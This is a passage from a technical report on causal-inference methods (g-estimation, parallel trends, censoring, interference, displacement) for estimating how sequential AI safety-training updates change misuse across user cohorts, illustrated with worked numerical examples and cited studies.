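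Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) show in *Selection and parallel trends* that if release decisions may depend in any way on earlier outcomes and their hidden causes, parallel trends requires deviations from the average to persist. If a cohort is 20 above the average this month, it must be expected to remain 20 above it next month without the update. Deviations caused by crazes or fraud campaigns rarely persist in this way.

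Suppose the 80 in the example was partly a spike that would have faded by 8 relative to the other cohorts. Without the update, the updated cohorts would then have gone to 77 instead of 85. The true effect is therefore −4 rather than −12, and two thirds of the apparent benefit would have happened anyway.

Sequential exchangeability requires comparing cohorts with the same latest misuse level, because that level influenced the release. Under parallel trends, however, this adjustment brings back the assumption the analyst was trying to avoid, that there is no hidden confounding. If an updated and a non-updated cohort both had a rate of 80 last month, subtracting 80 from each leaves a comparison of this month's levels. Assuming equal changes is then the same as assuming equal levels, which amounts to assuming no hidden confounding. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes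 this cancellation, and Shahn and colleagues leave the latest outcome out of the history for this reason.

Adjusting for past misuse can also introduce error. Suppose some cohorts normally have misuse of about 80 and others about 50, with random variation each month, and the developer updates the high-misuse cohorts for an unrecorded reason unrelated to recent figures. Comparing trends would give the right answer. But an analyst who matches cohorts that both had 65 last month has picked high-misuse cohorts in an unusually good month and low-misuse cohorts in an unusually bad one. Next month they return to about 80 and 50, and an update that did nothing appears to raise misuse by 30. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching on earlier outcomes has reduced bias in some settings and caused it through regression to the mean in others.

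The choice therefore depends on why the developer released the update. If the developer reacted to last month's figure and to nothing unrecorded, the analyst should adjust for that figure and compare levels. If there are lasting unrecorded differences between cohorts, that favours comparing trends without adjusting for the figure.

Permanent and temporary differences often occur together. According to *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences* (2024), Ashenfelter argued that trainees had permanently lower earnings than other people as well as a temporary dip. Zhang simulated this situation with a true effect of 0.5 for everyone. The plain comparison of trends overestimated the effect, and a doubly robust version that adjusted for the latest outcome was also heavily biased.

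If the developer reacts to how fast misuse is rising rather than how high it is, the analyst can adjust for past changes in misuse, which Shahn and colleagues allow in the history, though they exclude past levels. Suppose that some non-updated cohorts had a recent jump like the one in the updated cohorts, and that their misuse fell by 3 the next month, although misuse in non-updated cohorts as a whole rose by 5. Comparing the updated cohorts with the ones that had a similar jump gives −7 − (−3) = −4, the true effect. This works only if earlier levels do not themselves influence releases or later changes in misuse. A developer that releases an update whenever a cohort's misuse passes 75 violates that condition.

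Zhang proposes another solution for cases where the developer reacts to both recent misuse and lasting hidden traits. Temporary spikes average out over a long record, but lasting traits do not. The method therefore matches an updated cohort with non-updated ones that had both a similar latest outcome and a similar long-run record before the update. Zhang applied it to family planning programmes in the United States, which were more likely to start in counties with high recent fertility. The method estimated larger reductions in fertility than a comparison of trends did. If fading spikes had been the only source of bias, its estimates would have been smaller, so correcting for bias does not always shrink the estimate.

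The method needs many months without updates, which a developer that retrains often may not have. It also does not allow for a hidden cause that changes over time, so the bank's warning about a new group of scammers would still bias the estimate.

### Checking the months before release

An update cannot change misuse before its release, so the analyst can run a placebo test by comparing trends before that date. Suppose misuse rose from 62 to 80 in the month before the update among the cohorts that later got it, and from 49 to 50 among the others. The difference of 17 between the two increases is a clear sign of a spike in the cohorts that later got the update.

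Shahn and colleagues warn that passing such a test does not prove parallel trends. A private report that reaches the developer the day before release leaves no trace in the data from earlier months. If the analyst has already adjusted for past changes in misuse, a test that compares those changes automatically gives zero and is uninformative. Shahn and colleagues also consider the test suitable mainly for the first update a cohort receives. For later updates, the analyst would have to hold fixed traffic that earlier updates have already altered, and this adjustment can itself make trends differ.

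### Trying out violations of parallel trends

Because no test can confirm parallel trends, Shahn and colleagues suggest recalculating the estimates under a range of violations. They define a bias function, c, as the change in misuse that updated cohorts would have shown without the update, minus the change in non-updated cohorts with the same history. Under parallel trends, c is zero. For any other value, the analyst subtracts c from the blipped-down misuse of updated cohorts and solves the same estimating equation. In the two-month example, the estimate becomes −12 − c.

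| Assumed c | What would have happened without the update | Updated cohorts without the update | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | Misuse was still gathering pace | 89 | −16 |
| 0 | Parallel trends | 85 | −12 |
| −4 | The spike fades slightly | 81 | −8 |
| −8 | The spike fades as in the example above | 77 | −4 |
| −12 | The spike fades more | 73 | 0 |
| −16 | The spike fades strongly | 69 | +4 |

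The conclusion that the update reduced misuse holds unless the spike would have faded by 12 or more without the update. Each row also has a margin of error from chance variation.

The bias function can take different values for different histories, updates and months. A spike would probably fade fastest at first, so the analyst might set c to −8 for the first month and −3 for the second. The carryover estimate of −13 then becomes −13 + 8 + 3 = −2, assuming the second update's effect of −8 is right. Correcting only the first month would give −5.

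Choosing a plausible range for c is the hard part, but Ghanem and colleagues show how earlier data can help. If deviations from the average fade by a constant fraction, the bias from selecting on past outcomes is that fraction times the gap between the groups before the update. The gap in the example is 80 − 50 = 30. If, in months without updates, cohorts that were above the rest typically lost between 10 and 40 percent of their lead by the next month, then c is between −3 and −12, and the effect is between −9 and 0.

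The calculation covers only bias from information available before the release. If the developer learned from an incident report that a fraud campaign was about to start, misuse in the updated cohorts might have kept rising, and c could be positive. The range should then extend to positive values too.

The estimate is less sensitive when the cohorts' misuse levels are closer before the update. Ghanem and colleagues tested their approach on an American job training programme for which a randomized experiment had already given a reliable estimate. Comparing trends produced a large error, and their calculation correctly predicted its direction. Adjusting for participants' characteristics narrowed the gap and reduced the error. A developer could similarly compare cohorts with the same language, subscription tier and mix of topics, which may bring their misuse levels closer without matching on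 misuse itself.

### Cohorts that never get an update

One option is to compare updated cohorts only with those that never receive an update, assuming parallel trends between the two groups. Economists often make this assumption, in a version associated with Callaway and Sant'Anna. It fails when traffic changes over time and influences both later updates and the trend in misuse.

Suppose 100 cohorts do not get an update in January. In February, probing is high in 50 of them and low in the other 50. Without any updates, misuse would rise by 10 from February to March in the high-probing cohorts and stay level in the rest, an average rise of 5 across all 100. The developer then updates 40 of the high-probing cohorts and 10 of the low-probing ones. Of the 50 cohorts still without an update, only 10 have high probing, so misuse across those 50 rises by an average of 2.

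If the cohorts updated in January would have had the same even mix of high and low probing without the update, their misuse would have risen by 5. Comparing them with the never-updated cohorts makes the January update look worse by 3, because the never-updated group has unusually low probing. Cohorts whose probing rose would have been updated. G-estimation instead keeps all 100 cohorts in the comparison and subtracts the estimated effect of the February update from the misuse of the cohorts that received it.

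Shahn and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulation of a million units. Among units with the same starting characteristics, the average outcome would have risen by 0.37 without treatment, both in those that started treatment at the first opportunity and in those that did not. Among units that were never treated, it rose by only 0.27. Dukes, Shahn and colleagues (2026) add in *Difference-in-Differences for Heterogeneous Effects of General Treatment Strategies* that using units "not yet treated" when the outcome is measured as the comparison group has the same flaw, because this also selects units by their later treatment. If everything that influences both treatment and trends was fixed before the study began, the two assumptions are essentially equivalent.

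The version that Shahn and colleagues prefer is still restrictive, because it allows a hidden reason for release to affect the level of misuse but generally not future traffic. The bank's warning would satisfy this condition if the scammers added the same number of cases every month. If they also sent more probing requests over time, and probing was associated with faster growth in misuse, then misuse would grow at different rates in the updated and non-updated cohorts even without an update.

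### Floods and health insurance

The flood study described earlier uses parallel trends, and its model could serve as a template for carryover that fades. Shahn and colleagues assumed that counties with similar flood records since 1958 would have had the same trend in insurance take-up if no more floods had occurred. They modeled each flood's effect over 15 years as a quadratic function of the years since the flood, and let it vary with the calendar year and how often the county had flooded before. The estimated initial surge in take-up was larger for more recent floods, but did not differ significantly between counties that flooded often and those that rarely did.

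An analyst could fit the same kind of curve to an update. For example, the effect after t months might be

−12 + 4t − 0.4t²

This gives −12 at release and −2 after five months. But a curve with a squared term eventually reverses direction, and this one returns to −12 after ten months, which would imply that users had forgotten every workaround. A formula such as −12 × 0.7ᵗ also gives about −2 after five months, but then keeps shrinking towards zero. The choice between the two formulas matters most for months beyond the data.

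The parallel trends assumption is more plausible for floods than for safety updates, because insurance sales do not cause floods, whereas developers do respond to misuse. The flood study is therefore more useful for learning how to model carryover than for judging whether parallel trends would hold for safety updates.

Medicaid expansion is closer to a release decision, since state governments chose whether and when to expand. Dukes and colleagues assumed parallel trends among counties with similar unemployment, population, racial makeup and urbanization. They estimated that expanding in 2014 lowered the uninsured share of low-income adults in the first year by 4.1 percentage points where unemployment had been 5 percent, and by 5.6 points where it had been 9 percent. A year later the reductions were 4.7 and 7.8 points. For states that expanded in 2015, the first-year reduction was smaller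 where unemployment had been higher, at 3.3 points for 5 percent unemployment and 2.0 points for 9 percent. A developer might likewise find that probing predicts a larger effect for one update and a smaller effect for the next. A model that pooled parameters across updates would not show this difference.

### Randomized offers that customers can decline

A developer may be unable to make business customers accept an update but still be able to choose who is offered it first. If it chooses at random, the offers can serve as an instrument, something that changes who gets the update but affects misuse in no other way. Robins's 1994 paper on structural nested mean models addressed the same problem in medicine, where patients in randomized trials do not always take the treatment they are assigned.

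Suppose the developer offers an update to a random half of its customers, and 60 percent of that half accept. The other half cannot get the update.

| Group | Share of its half | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offered and accepted | 60% | 40 |
| Offered and declined | 40% | 85 |
| All with an offer | 100% | 58 |
| All without an offer | 100% | 61 |

Customers who accepted the update had a misuse rate 45 lower than those who declined (40 versus 85), mostly because customers who decline misuse the model more anyway. The offers were random, so 60 percent of the customers without an offer would also have accepted one. If an offer alone changes nothing, the other 40 percent have a rate of 85. The overall rate among customers without an offer is 61, so the would-be accepters must average 45. The update therefore lowers misuse by 5, from 45 to 40, among customers who accept it.

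A shorter calculation gives the same result. The offer changed average misuse by −3 and the share of updated customers by 0.6, and −3 / 0.6 = −5. G-estimation does this by looking for the effect ψ at which

(Z − 0.5) × (Y − ψA) averages zero

where Z is 1 for customers with an offer and 0.5 is the probability of getting one. The equation never uses the probability that a customer accepts, so hidden reasons for accepting do not bias it. Vansteelandt and Joffe consider structural nested models better suited than the other g-methods to situations with hidden confounding. To study a sequence of updates this way, the developer would have to randomize a new offer for each one.

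The offer must not affect misuse except through the update. Suppose the email announcing the update also warns customers about fraud, and some respond by checking their own users more carefully. *Sensitivity Analysis of G-estimators to Invalid Instrumental Variables* (2022) proves that the size of such a direct effect cannot be estimated from the data, and recommends trying a range of values that experts consider plausible. If the email alone lowers misuse by 1, only −2 of the −3 comes from the update, and its effect is −2 / 0.6 ≈ −3.3. The error is much larger when few customers accept the update. If only 10 percent had accepted, the same email would have shifted the estimate by 10.

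## Users who leave, arrive or share workarounds

The calculations so far assume that each cohort keeps the same users and that its misuse depends only on the updates it received. In practice, users leave when a model refuses too much, open new accounts, and tell one another which workarounds still work.

### Users who leave

A hypothetical updated cohort has 10,000 accounts, 8,000 held by light users and 2,000 by heavy probers. Without the update, everyone would have kept using the product, and over the next month the light users would have produced 100 cases of misuse and the heavy probers 500. With the update, 10 percent of the light users and half of the heavy probers leave. The remaining light users produce 72 cases that month, and the remaining heavy probers produce 200.

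If the outcome is misuse on this product, no data are missing, because users who have left contribute zero cases. The update then prevents 600 − 272 = 328 cases. If the outcome is harm anywhere, the developer doesn't know the outcomes for the 1,800 users who left.

Statisticians call this censoring and often correct for it with weights. *Semiparametric estimation of structural failure time model in continuous-time processes* (2018) explains the idea as passing the weight of people who leave to similar people who stay. Each remaining user is weighted by one divided by the probability of staying, given the user's history. A heavy prober who stays counts 1 / 0.5 = 2 times and a light user 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times, so the weighted total is 400 + 80 = 480 cases.

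The probabilities of staying multiply over several months. If half of the heavy probers stay in the first month and 80 percent of those stay in the second, each one who remains counts 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 times. *Doubly Robust Goodness-of-Fit Test of Coarse Structural Nested Mean Models* uses such weights for HIV patients, but its weights cover only the months between the treatment decision and the outcome. It also uses the same weights in the model that predicts the outcome.

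The weights are correct only if the recorded history contains everything that both predicts misuse and affects who leaves. *Semiparametric efficient estimation of structural nested mean models with irregularly spaced observations* (2018) states this condition for patients. It fails if, among heavy probers with identical records, those with the worst intentions leave first. The weights also require that some users with each history stay, because if every heavy prober left, no remaining users could represent them.

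Even when both conditions hold, the developer may not want the 480, which is the misuse that would have occurred if nobody had left. Patients who drop out of a study still have their illness, so weighting recovers an outcome that exists. But users who switch to another provider stop using the updated model, and what they do next depends on how much the other model refuses.

| What the departed users do | Their cases | All cases | Effect of the update |
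|---|---|---|---|
| Stop misusing AI | 0 | 272 | −328 |
| Behave like similar users who stayed | 208 | 480 | −120 |
| Find a model as permissive as the old one | 260 | 532 | −68 |

The developer's logs are the same in all three rows. Weighting is more convincing for users who stay on the product but disappear from the data, for instance by switching to temporary chats that the developer doesn't analyse. They still use the updated model, so similar users who remain visible are a better guide to their behaviour. Even then, users may switch to hide misuse.

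### Users who arrive

G-estimation compares units with the same history. A new account has no history, so an analysis of individual accounts would compare a banned user who returns under a new account with people trying the product for the first time.

In February 2026, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister about such a case. The company had shut down a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return failed to detect this person's second account. According to CP24 (2026), a Canadian news outlet, the company found that account only after police named the killer.

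*Grok'd* (2026), an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), looked at an hour of requests to Grok on X on January 7, 2026. CIR had suspected that people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts dated from 2025, but several others were older. A recent account also doesn't necessarily belong to a returning user, so this case doesn't show how common returning is.

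An analyst can follow a closed set of accounts, such as all those open on the day before release, or a fixed cohort defined by, for example, region and tier, whose members may change. Suppose an update leads refused users to repeat their requests so often that the developer notices and bans 100 accounts, which had produced 300 cases of misuse a month. Sixty of the owners return under new accounts and produce 180 cases a month. Monthly misuse falls by 300 cases in the closed set but by only 120 in the fixed cohort, which includes the new accounts.

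The closed set measures what happens on existing accounts, and the fixed cohort measures misuse in the part of the product it covers. A developer who wants to know how much harmful help the product gives needs the fixed cohort. The cohort has a history even when many of its accounts do not, so g-estimation works as before. But misuse in the cohort could fall because the same people behaved better or because different people came. A marketing campaign that brings in many harmless users would lower the cohort's rate per conversation, so the analyst has to record such campaigns if they coincide with releases.

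A closed set of accounts also shrinks as users leave. If 5 percent leave each month, 54 percent remain after a year. The analyst could define a new set at each release. This works for estimating the effect of the newest update, because the set's membership is settled before the decision about that update. It doesn't work for estimating carryover from earlier updates, because they helped determine who is in the new set.

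The gap between the two measures probably varies by tier. CIR points out that banned users find it harder to return when an account needs billing details, although some services accept cryptocurrency. Closed sets may therefore exaggerate an update's benefit more among free users than among paying ones.

### When visits are irregular

A developer can observe misuse only when people use the product, and an update can change how often they do. Suppose half the users visit on ten days a month and misuse the model on 2 percent of those days. The other half visit on two days and misuse it on 10 percent of them. Per visit, the misuse rate is

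(10 × 2% + 2 × 10%) / 12 ≈ 3.3%

If an update then halves the second group's visits and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 2.7 percent, even though nobody behaves differently during a visit. Weighting each visit by one divided by the person's visit rate removes this effect, and the weighted rate is 6 percent both before and after the update.

Hong, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine such weights with g-estimation in *Multivariate Zero-Inflated Causal Model for Regional Mobility Restriction Effects on Consumer Spending*. They studied 22,666 customers of an Indian retail chain from February to July 2020. The treatment was a day on which visits to shops in the customer's region, as measured by Google, were more than 45 percent below their pre-pandemic level. The outcomes were spending in seven categories of goods. "Zero-inflated" means that many of the spending amounts are zero, because customers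 buy nothing from most categories on a given trip.

The method has four steps:

1. Model the probability of a restricted day, given the region's history.
2. Model how often each customer visits, given past purchases, the region's history and whether the day is restricted.
3. Choose a multiplicative blip model for the effect of a restriction on spending.
4. Find the effects at which (A − p) × (U − u) / v averages zero over all visits.

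The last step uses the usual estimating equation, with restricted days in place of updates and spending in place of misuse, but also divides by v, the customer's relative visit rate. The estimates are consistent if either the spending model is correct or the restriction and visit models are both correct.

Only two of the 27 estimated parameters were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and both concern fresh food. One was −0.88, for the additional effect of a restriction when the day was a holiday. On the ratio scale that is a factor of about 0.41, so restrictions reduced fresh food spending much more on holidays than on other days. The other was +1.44, for the time since the national lockdown began, so the effect of restrictions moved steadily towards higher spending. When Hong and colleagues tried other thresholds between 40 and 50 percent instead of 45 percent,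 both estimates kept their signs but were less certain.

This approach is difficult to apply to safety updates for two reasons. Hong and colleagues assume that customers' behaviour does not influence the restrictions, but developers release updates because of what users do. Their model also includes only the effect of today's restriction on today's spending, not any carryover to later days.

With visit weights, the analyst also estimates something different: behaviour per visit, as though the update had not changed how often people visit. For total misuse on the product, a day without a visit counts as zero, and the analyst can add up each cohort's cases without visit weights. The weights are more useful when the checking, rather than the misuse, is irregular, for instance when human reviewers look at an account more often after a suspicious request.

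People may also stop visiting permanently. *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data* (2025) reports that visit weights alone give biased results in that case, and that multiplying them by dropout weights reduces the bias. In data from a depression trial, the combined weights gave higher estimates of average symptom scores late in the study. But the method assumes that the analyst can tell when someone has dropped out, which is difficult when the user of an inactive account may still return.

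### When one cohort's update changes another's misuse

Suppose the misuse rate is 50 if no cohort gets an update and 35 if all of them do. The developer updates a random half of the cohorts, and some blocked users move to accounts that still have the old model.

| Rollout | Updated cohorts | Non-updated cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody updated | – | 50 |
| Half updated | 30 | 58 |
| Everyone updated | 35 | – |

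The half-and-half comparison gives 30 − 58 = −28, almost twice what full release achieves. This is interference, in which one cohort's update changes misuse in another. The error has two parts:

−28 + (58 − 50) + (35 − 30) = −15

The first correction accounts for misuse that moved into the non-updated cohorts. The second accounts for blocked users who would have moved during a partial rollout but have nowhere to go at full release, so some of them keep trying where they are. Random assignment does not remove the need for either correction.

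Shared workarounds raise misuse in both groups instead of moving it from one to the other. Suppose users in the updated half find phrasings that get past the new refusals and post them online. The phrasings also work on the old model, so misuse rises by 6 in every cohort, from 35 to 41 in updated cohorts and from 50 to 56 in the others. The comparison still gives −15 because the increase cancels out. But if full release leads to the same workarounds, it will reduce misuse from 50 to 41, a drop of only 9. The drop could be even smaller, since twice as many users would be looking for ways around the refusals.

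Interference can also hide part of an update's benefit. If users hear that the model now refuses, some in non-updated cohorts may give up without trying. Misuse in those cohorts might fall from 50 to 44, and an update that lowers misuse by 15 would appear to lower it by only 9.

With no limits on interference, each cohort has an unmanageable number of potential outcomes. Han and colleagues count one for every possible assignment of all treatments to all units, which for ten cohorts and two updates is 2²⁰, or about a million, per cohort. The difference between treating everyone and treating no one, which they call the total effect, is still well defined, but estimating it requires an assumption about which units affect which others.

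### Clusters and exposure mappings

*Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends with Interference* (Shahn, Zivich and Renson, 2024) extends structural nested mean models using the parallel trends version of g-estimation.

The simpler way is to group units into clusters and assume that interference stays inside them. An earlier study treated each person's two eyes as a cluster, since medication in one eye might affect pressure in the other. The blip then describes the effect of a whole pattern of treatment on every unit in the cluster. A developer could treat all the subscription tiers in one country as a cluster, because the same person can hold a free account and a paid one. Positivity then requires that, whatever a cluster's history, there is some chance that none of its cohorts gets the next update. A developer could update all the cohorts in half of the countries without violating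 this, but not half of the cohorts in every country.

The cost is a smaller sample. If 1,600 cohorts form 200 clusters of eight, the analyst has only 200 independent units.

The other extension uses an exposure mapping, a rule that summarizes how other units' treatments affect each unit. For updates, the summary might be the share of linked accounts that have the new model. Each cohort then has a two-part treatment, its own update (a) and this share (h), and the blip covers both. One possible model is

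ψ₁a + ψ₂h + ψ₃ah

If every cohort is linked to every other, the numbers from the half-and-half rollout give parameters of −25, 16 and −6. A cohort without the update has 16 × 0.5 = 8 more cases per 100,000 when half of its linked accounts are updated. At full release, the effect is −25 + 16 − 6 = −15 cases per 100,000.

The developer could not have estimated these parameters from the half-and-half rollout alone, because h is 0.5 in every cohort. It would need several separate groups of linked cohorts and would have to update a different share of each group, including none in some groups. Parallel trends also has to hold for both parts of the treatment, so apart from any effect of the update, misuse must have followed the same trend in cohorts whose neighbours received an update as in cohorts whose neighbours did not.

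Shahn, Zivich and Renson tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 units arranged in a line and two treatment times. Each unit's outcome depended on its own treatment and on whether any of its neighbours received treatment. A hidden trait made treatment more likely and raised the outcome by a constant amount, so parallel trends held. The table gives the effects of treatment at the first time, in arbitrary units.

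| Who received treatment | Immediate effect | Effect one period later |
|---|---|---|
| The unit only | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| At least one neighbour only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.30 | 1.05 |

The average estimates matched all six true values to two decimals, and the method was equally accurate for the effects of treatment at the second time. It also recovered all seven parameters in a second simulation, with 10,000 clusters of two units each.

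Both simulations used the true mapping in the analysis, so they show that the method works when the analyst knows the mapping. How to measure uncertainty when units form a network is also unsolved. In a further simulation by Shahn, Zivich and Renson, a bootstrap that treated units as independent overstated the standard errors by about 13 to 42 percent, and it might understate them in other networks.

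### Why online links are hard to map

Counties have borders, so a researcher can at least list each one's neighbours, but the mapping is still often a guess. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) notes that researchers often choose mappings for simplicity rather than because they reflect the real mechanism. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (2026) treats some error as often inevitable and works out what the estimates mean when the mapping is wrong. In an application to Puerto Rico, *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025) accepts such error and uses a few simple mappings to define interpretable effects, without trying to capture every channel.

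A wrong mapping puts affected units in the comparison group. Suppose an analyst assumes that interference stays within countries, but workarounds and account-sharing offers spread by language. Affected cohorts have a misuse rate of 58 and unaffected cohorts a rate of 50, so the true spillover is 8. If half of the cohorts that the analyst considers unaffected are affected, their average is 54 and the estimated spillover is 58 − 54 = 4.

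Online communities make such mistakes likely. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied people on 4chan, an anonymous message board, who make and request sexual images of others without their consent. People there share tutorials, customized models and links to outside services. A developer can't see which of its users read these threads, and a reader in one country may be using advice from someone in another.

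If a post sharing a workaround reaches users everywhere on the same day, no unexposed cohorts remain for comparison. The same problem arises when an update launches to everyone at once, because no cohorts remain without the update.

Copied text may provide some evidence of which cohorts are linked. CIR found similar or repeated wording in more than half of the Grok requests it collected, including dozens of near-identical prompts. A developer could treat two cohorts as linked if the same unusual prompt tends to appear in both within a few days. The developer should measure these links before the update, because the update may create new ones.

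### Displacement to other providers

When misuse moves to another company's model, the first company's logs show only that it stopped. The user's account often stays active, so weighting for departure would not correct for this. For example, someone can keep using ChatGPT for homework and send harmful requests elsewhere. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users of AI chat products had used an average of 2.8 of them, and only 17.6 percent used just one. People who misuse AI may differ from the survey's respondents, but they have at least as much reason to keep alternatives.

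Some customers rarely switch providers. *When the Model Retires* (2026) used public code records to track what open-source applications did when a provider retired the model they relied on. Among 2,236 changes that named a new model, only 8 percent went to a different provider. Retiring a model isn't the same as making it refuse more, and most of these applications presumably had no harmful purpose, but the study does show that outside records can reveal moves that no single provider would see in full.

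The most detailed recent evidence on displacement concerns a law and a website rather than an AI model. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down. The study tracks weekly activity on 4chan and two other sites, labeled A and B, from November 2024 to September 2025.

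They used the synthetic control method. For each section of a site that hosts such images, they built a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that followed the same path as that section before April 28. The estimated effect is the gap between the section and this mix after that date. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis, treating each comparison section in turn as the affected one, and ranked the results. The p-value is the section's rank divided by the number of sections, so with ten sections it can't be lower than 0.10.

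| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Site A, AI and fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, AI and fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
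| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose in the sections most closely tied to AI, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between sites rather than reducing it. There are precedents, such as MrDeepfakes itself, which opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018. The data are good evidence against a large overall fall on these sites, but weaker evidence that the new activity came from MrDeepfakes. The researchers did not track individual users between sites. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), and the section on site A alone gained more than five times that. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier near its end, many of the additional posts probably had another source.

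Better image generators are one possible explanation, because they would increase activity in the AI sections but not in the comparison sections. The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, since activity on site A began to rise in March, around a British regulatory deadline, and 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25. The method also has an interference problem. If people stopped posting in the comparison sections and moved to the AI section of the same site, they would widen the gap both by adding activity to the AI section and by lowering the baseline.

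As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure displacement after a safety-training update. A single company may struggle to track displacement even between its own products. When X introduced its paywall, for example, CIR found that the Grok website required no login, so there was no account to match.

Several kinds of outside data could help. Volunteers could share their activity across all the AI products they use, although people who misuse AI are unlikely to sign up. Providers could compare encrypted account identifiers, but this would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Police and victim reports cover harm from any model, but they arrive late and miss many cases. *From Celebrities to Anyone* traced images to the models that made them, and an analyst who did this repeatedly could see whether one model's share falls after an update while another's rises.

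To use any of these in g-estimation, the analyst has to divide the outside data into the same cohorts as the rollout. This is feasible when a language is spoken mainly in one country. If Japanese accounts get an update two months before Korean ones, the analyst can compare changes in abuse on Japanese and Korean forums, whichever model people used. It is harder with English-language forums, because they draw users from dozens of countries and their posts rarely show whether the author's account had the update.

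## Which questions about a sequence of updates the estimates can answer

A developer can use the estimated blips of its updates to work out what misuse would have been under other release plans. For some plans, the assumptions behind the estimates are enough, but others require further assumptions that data on past releases can't confirm.

### Misuse without any updates

The easiest question is how much misuse there would have been with no updates at all. The analyst removes every estimated effect from the misuse of the cohorts that received it, then averages over all cohorts. In the example of 1,600 cohorts, g-estimation gave effects of −6 and −10. Adding 10 back for the 1,000 cohorts with the second update and 6 for the 800 with the first raises average misuse from the observed 40.75 to 50. The updates, as the developer actually released them, therefore lowered misuse by 9.25:

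First update: 0.5 × 6 = 3

Second update: 0.625 × 10 = 6.25

Dukes and colleagues show that this total impact follows directly from the blips. The calculation needs no extra assumption because it removes updates only from cohorts that received them, and a blip is an update's effect among those cohorts.

The 3 in the split is how much the first update would have reduced average misuse if the second had never been released. Withholding the first update and otherwise carrying on as before would have raised average misuse by 4.25, from 40.75 to 45. The increase is larger than 3 because fewer cohorts would then have received the second update. The split counts the additional 1.25 towards the second update, even though the first update prompted the extra releases of the second.

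The analyst can also ask what would have happened if the developer had stopped partway. Removing only the second update gives an average of 47. Shahn and colleagues show how to do this for any group of cohorts defined only by the history before updates stop. For example, cohorts with high probing averaged 45.2, and would have averaged 52.7 without the second update. The analyst can't in general also remove the first update from this group, because probing came after it. The first update's blip is an average over all cohorts that received it, and the update's effect may have been different in those where probing then rose.

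The "no updates" figure of 50 also doesn't account for the developer's other decisions. If the developer had actually stopped retraining, it would probably have banned more accounts or added filters.

### Misuse if every cohort had received both updates

Blips describe only the cohorts that received an update, so they alone cannot tell us what misuse would have been if all 1,600 cohorts had received both. The same arithmetic gives 50 − 6 − 10 = 34, but this assumes that each update would have had the same effect in the cohorts that went without it.

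Vansteelandt and Joffe handle this with what they call current treatment interaction functions. For the second update, the function r is its average effect in cohorts that received it, minus the average effect it would have had in cohorts with the same history that did not. If γ is the blip, the average effect over both kinds of cohort is

γ − r × (share of cohorts without the update)

The data contain no information about r, because nobody observes what an update would have done in a cohort that never got it. The answer of 34 assumes r is zero.

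In the original example, the developer drew the cohorts for the second update at random among those with the same level of probing, so r really is zero. Suppose instead that it had picked 75 percent of the first-update cohorts by hand, choosing those where the new refusals worked best in testing. The second update lowers misuse by 10 in the chosen cohorts, but would lower it by only 2 in the others. Without it, both kinds would have had the same average misuse, so sequential exchangeability still holds and the blip of −10 is correct. But r is −10 − (−2) = −8, and the average effect is

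−10 − (−8 × 0.25) = −8

Releasing both updates everywhere would then bring misuse down to 36, not 34. The developer's table of results would be the same in both cases.

Vansteelandt and Joffe show that r is zero under a stronger form of sequential exchangeability. This form requires that, given history, the update decision be unrelated to the misuse a cohort would show under any sequence of updates, not only under no further updates. Lewis and Syrgkanis assume the stronger form from the start. Vansteelandt and Joffe call the stronger assumption mild, but it is demanding when a developer tries to send updates where they will do the most good.

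When the assumption is doubtful, the analyst can try a range of values for r. If the second update's effect in the hand-picked example's remaining cohorts could be anywhere from 0 to −10, the estimate of misuse under full release is between 34 and 36.5. The range is narrow because only a quarter of the first-update cohorts did not receive the second update. If three quarters had not received it, the range would be 34 to 41.5.

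Predicting the result of full release is also harder when an update's effect depends on traffic that earlier updates changed. Suppose the second update lowered misuse by 14 where probing was high and by 10 elsewhere. If no cohort gets the first update, half of them have high probing and the average effect is −12. If every cohort gets it, all of them have high probing and the average effect is −14. The analyst therefore has to predict probing too. That is simple with one yes-or-no measurement, but with hundreds of traffic variables it requires the modelling that structural nested models otherwise avoid.

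Vansteelandt and Joffe mention another approach, fitting a second model with full release as its reference regime, which gives average misuse under full release directly. However, a developer usually wants to compare full release with no updates, and two separately fitted models may give contradictory results. Neither approach corrects for interference.

### A different order or timing

If the first update targeted fraud and the second targeted malware, a developer might wonder whether it should have released them in the opposite order.

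Consider again the case where misuse averages 60 with neither update, 45 with only the fraud update, 50 with only the malware update and 40 with both. The fraud update reduces misuse by 15 if we count it first and by 10 if we count it after the malware update. The order of counting changes only how we divide the total reduction of 20 between the two updates. None of these numbers is for a world in which the malware update came out first.

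If no cohort received the malware update first and the fraud update second, the records can't show how the fraud update would have worked in that position. Cohorts that skipped the fraud update show how the malware update works on its own, but only in the month when the developer released it. A model can fill the gap by assuming, for instance, that each update works equally well in either month and that their effects overlap equally in either order. But the overlap may depend on the order, because workarounds that users learned against fraud refusals may help them get past malware refusals more than the reverse.

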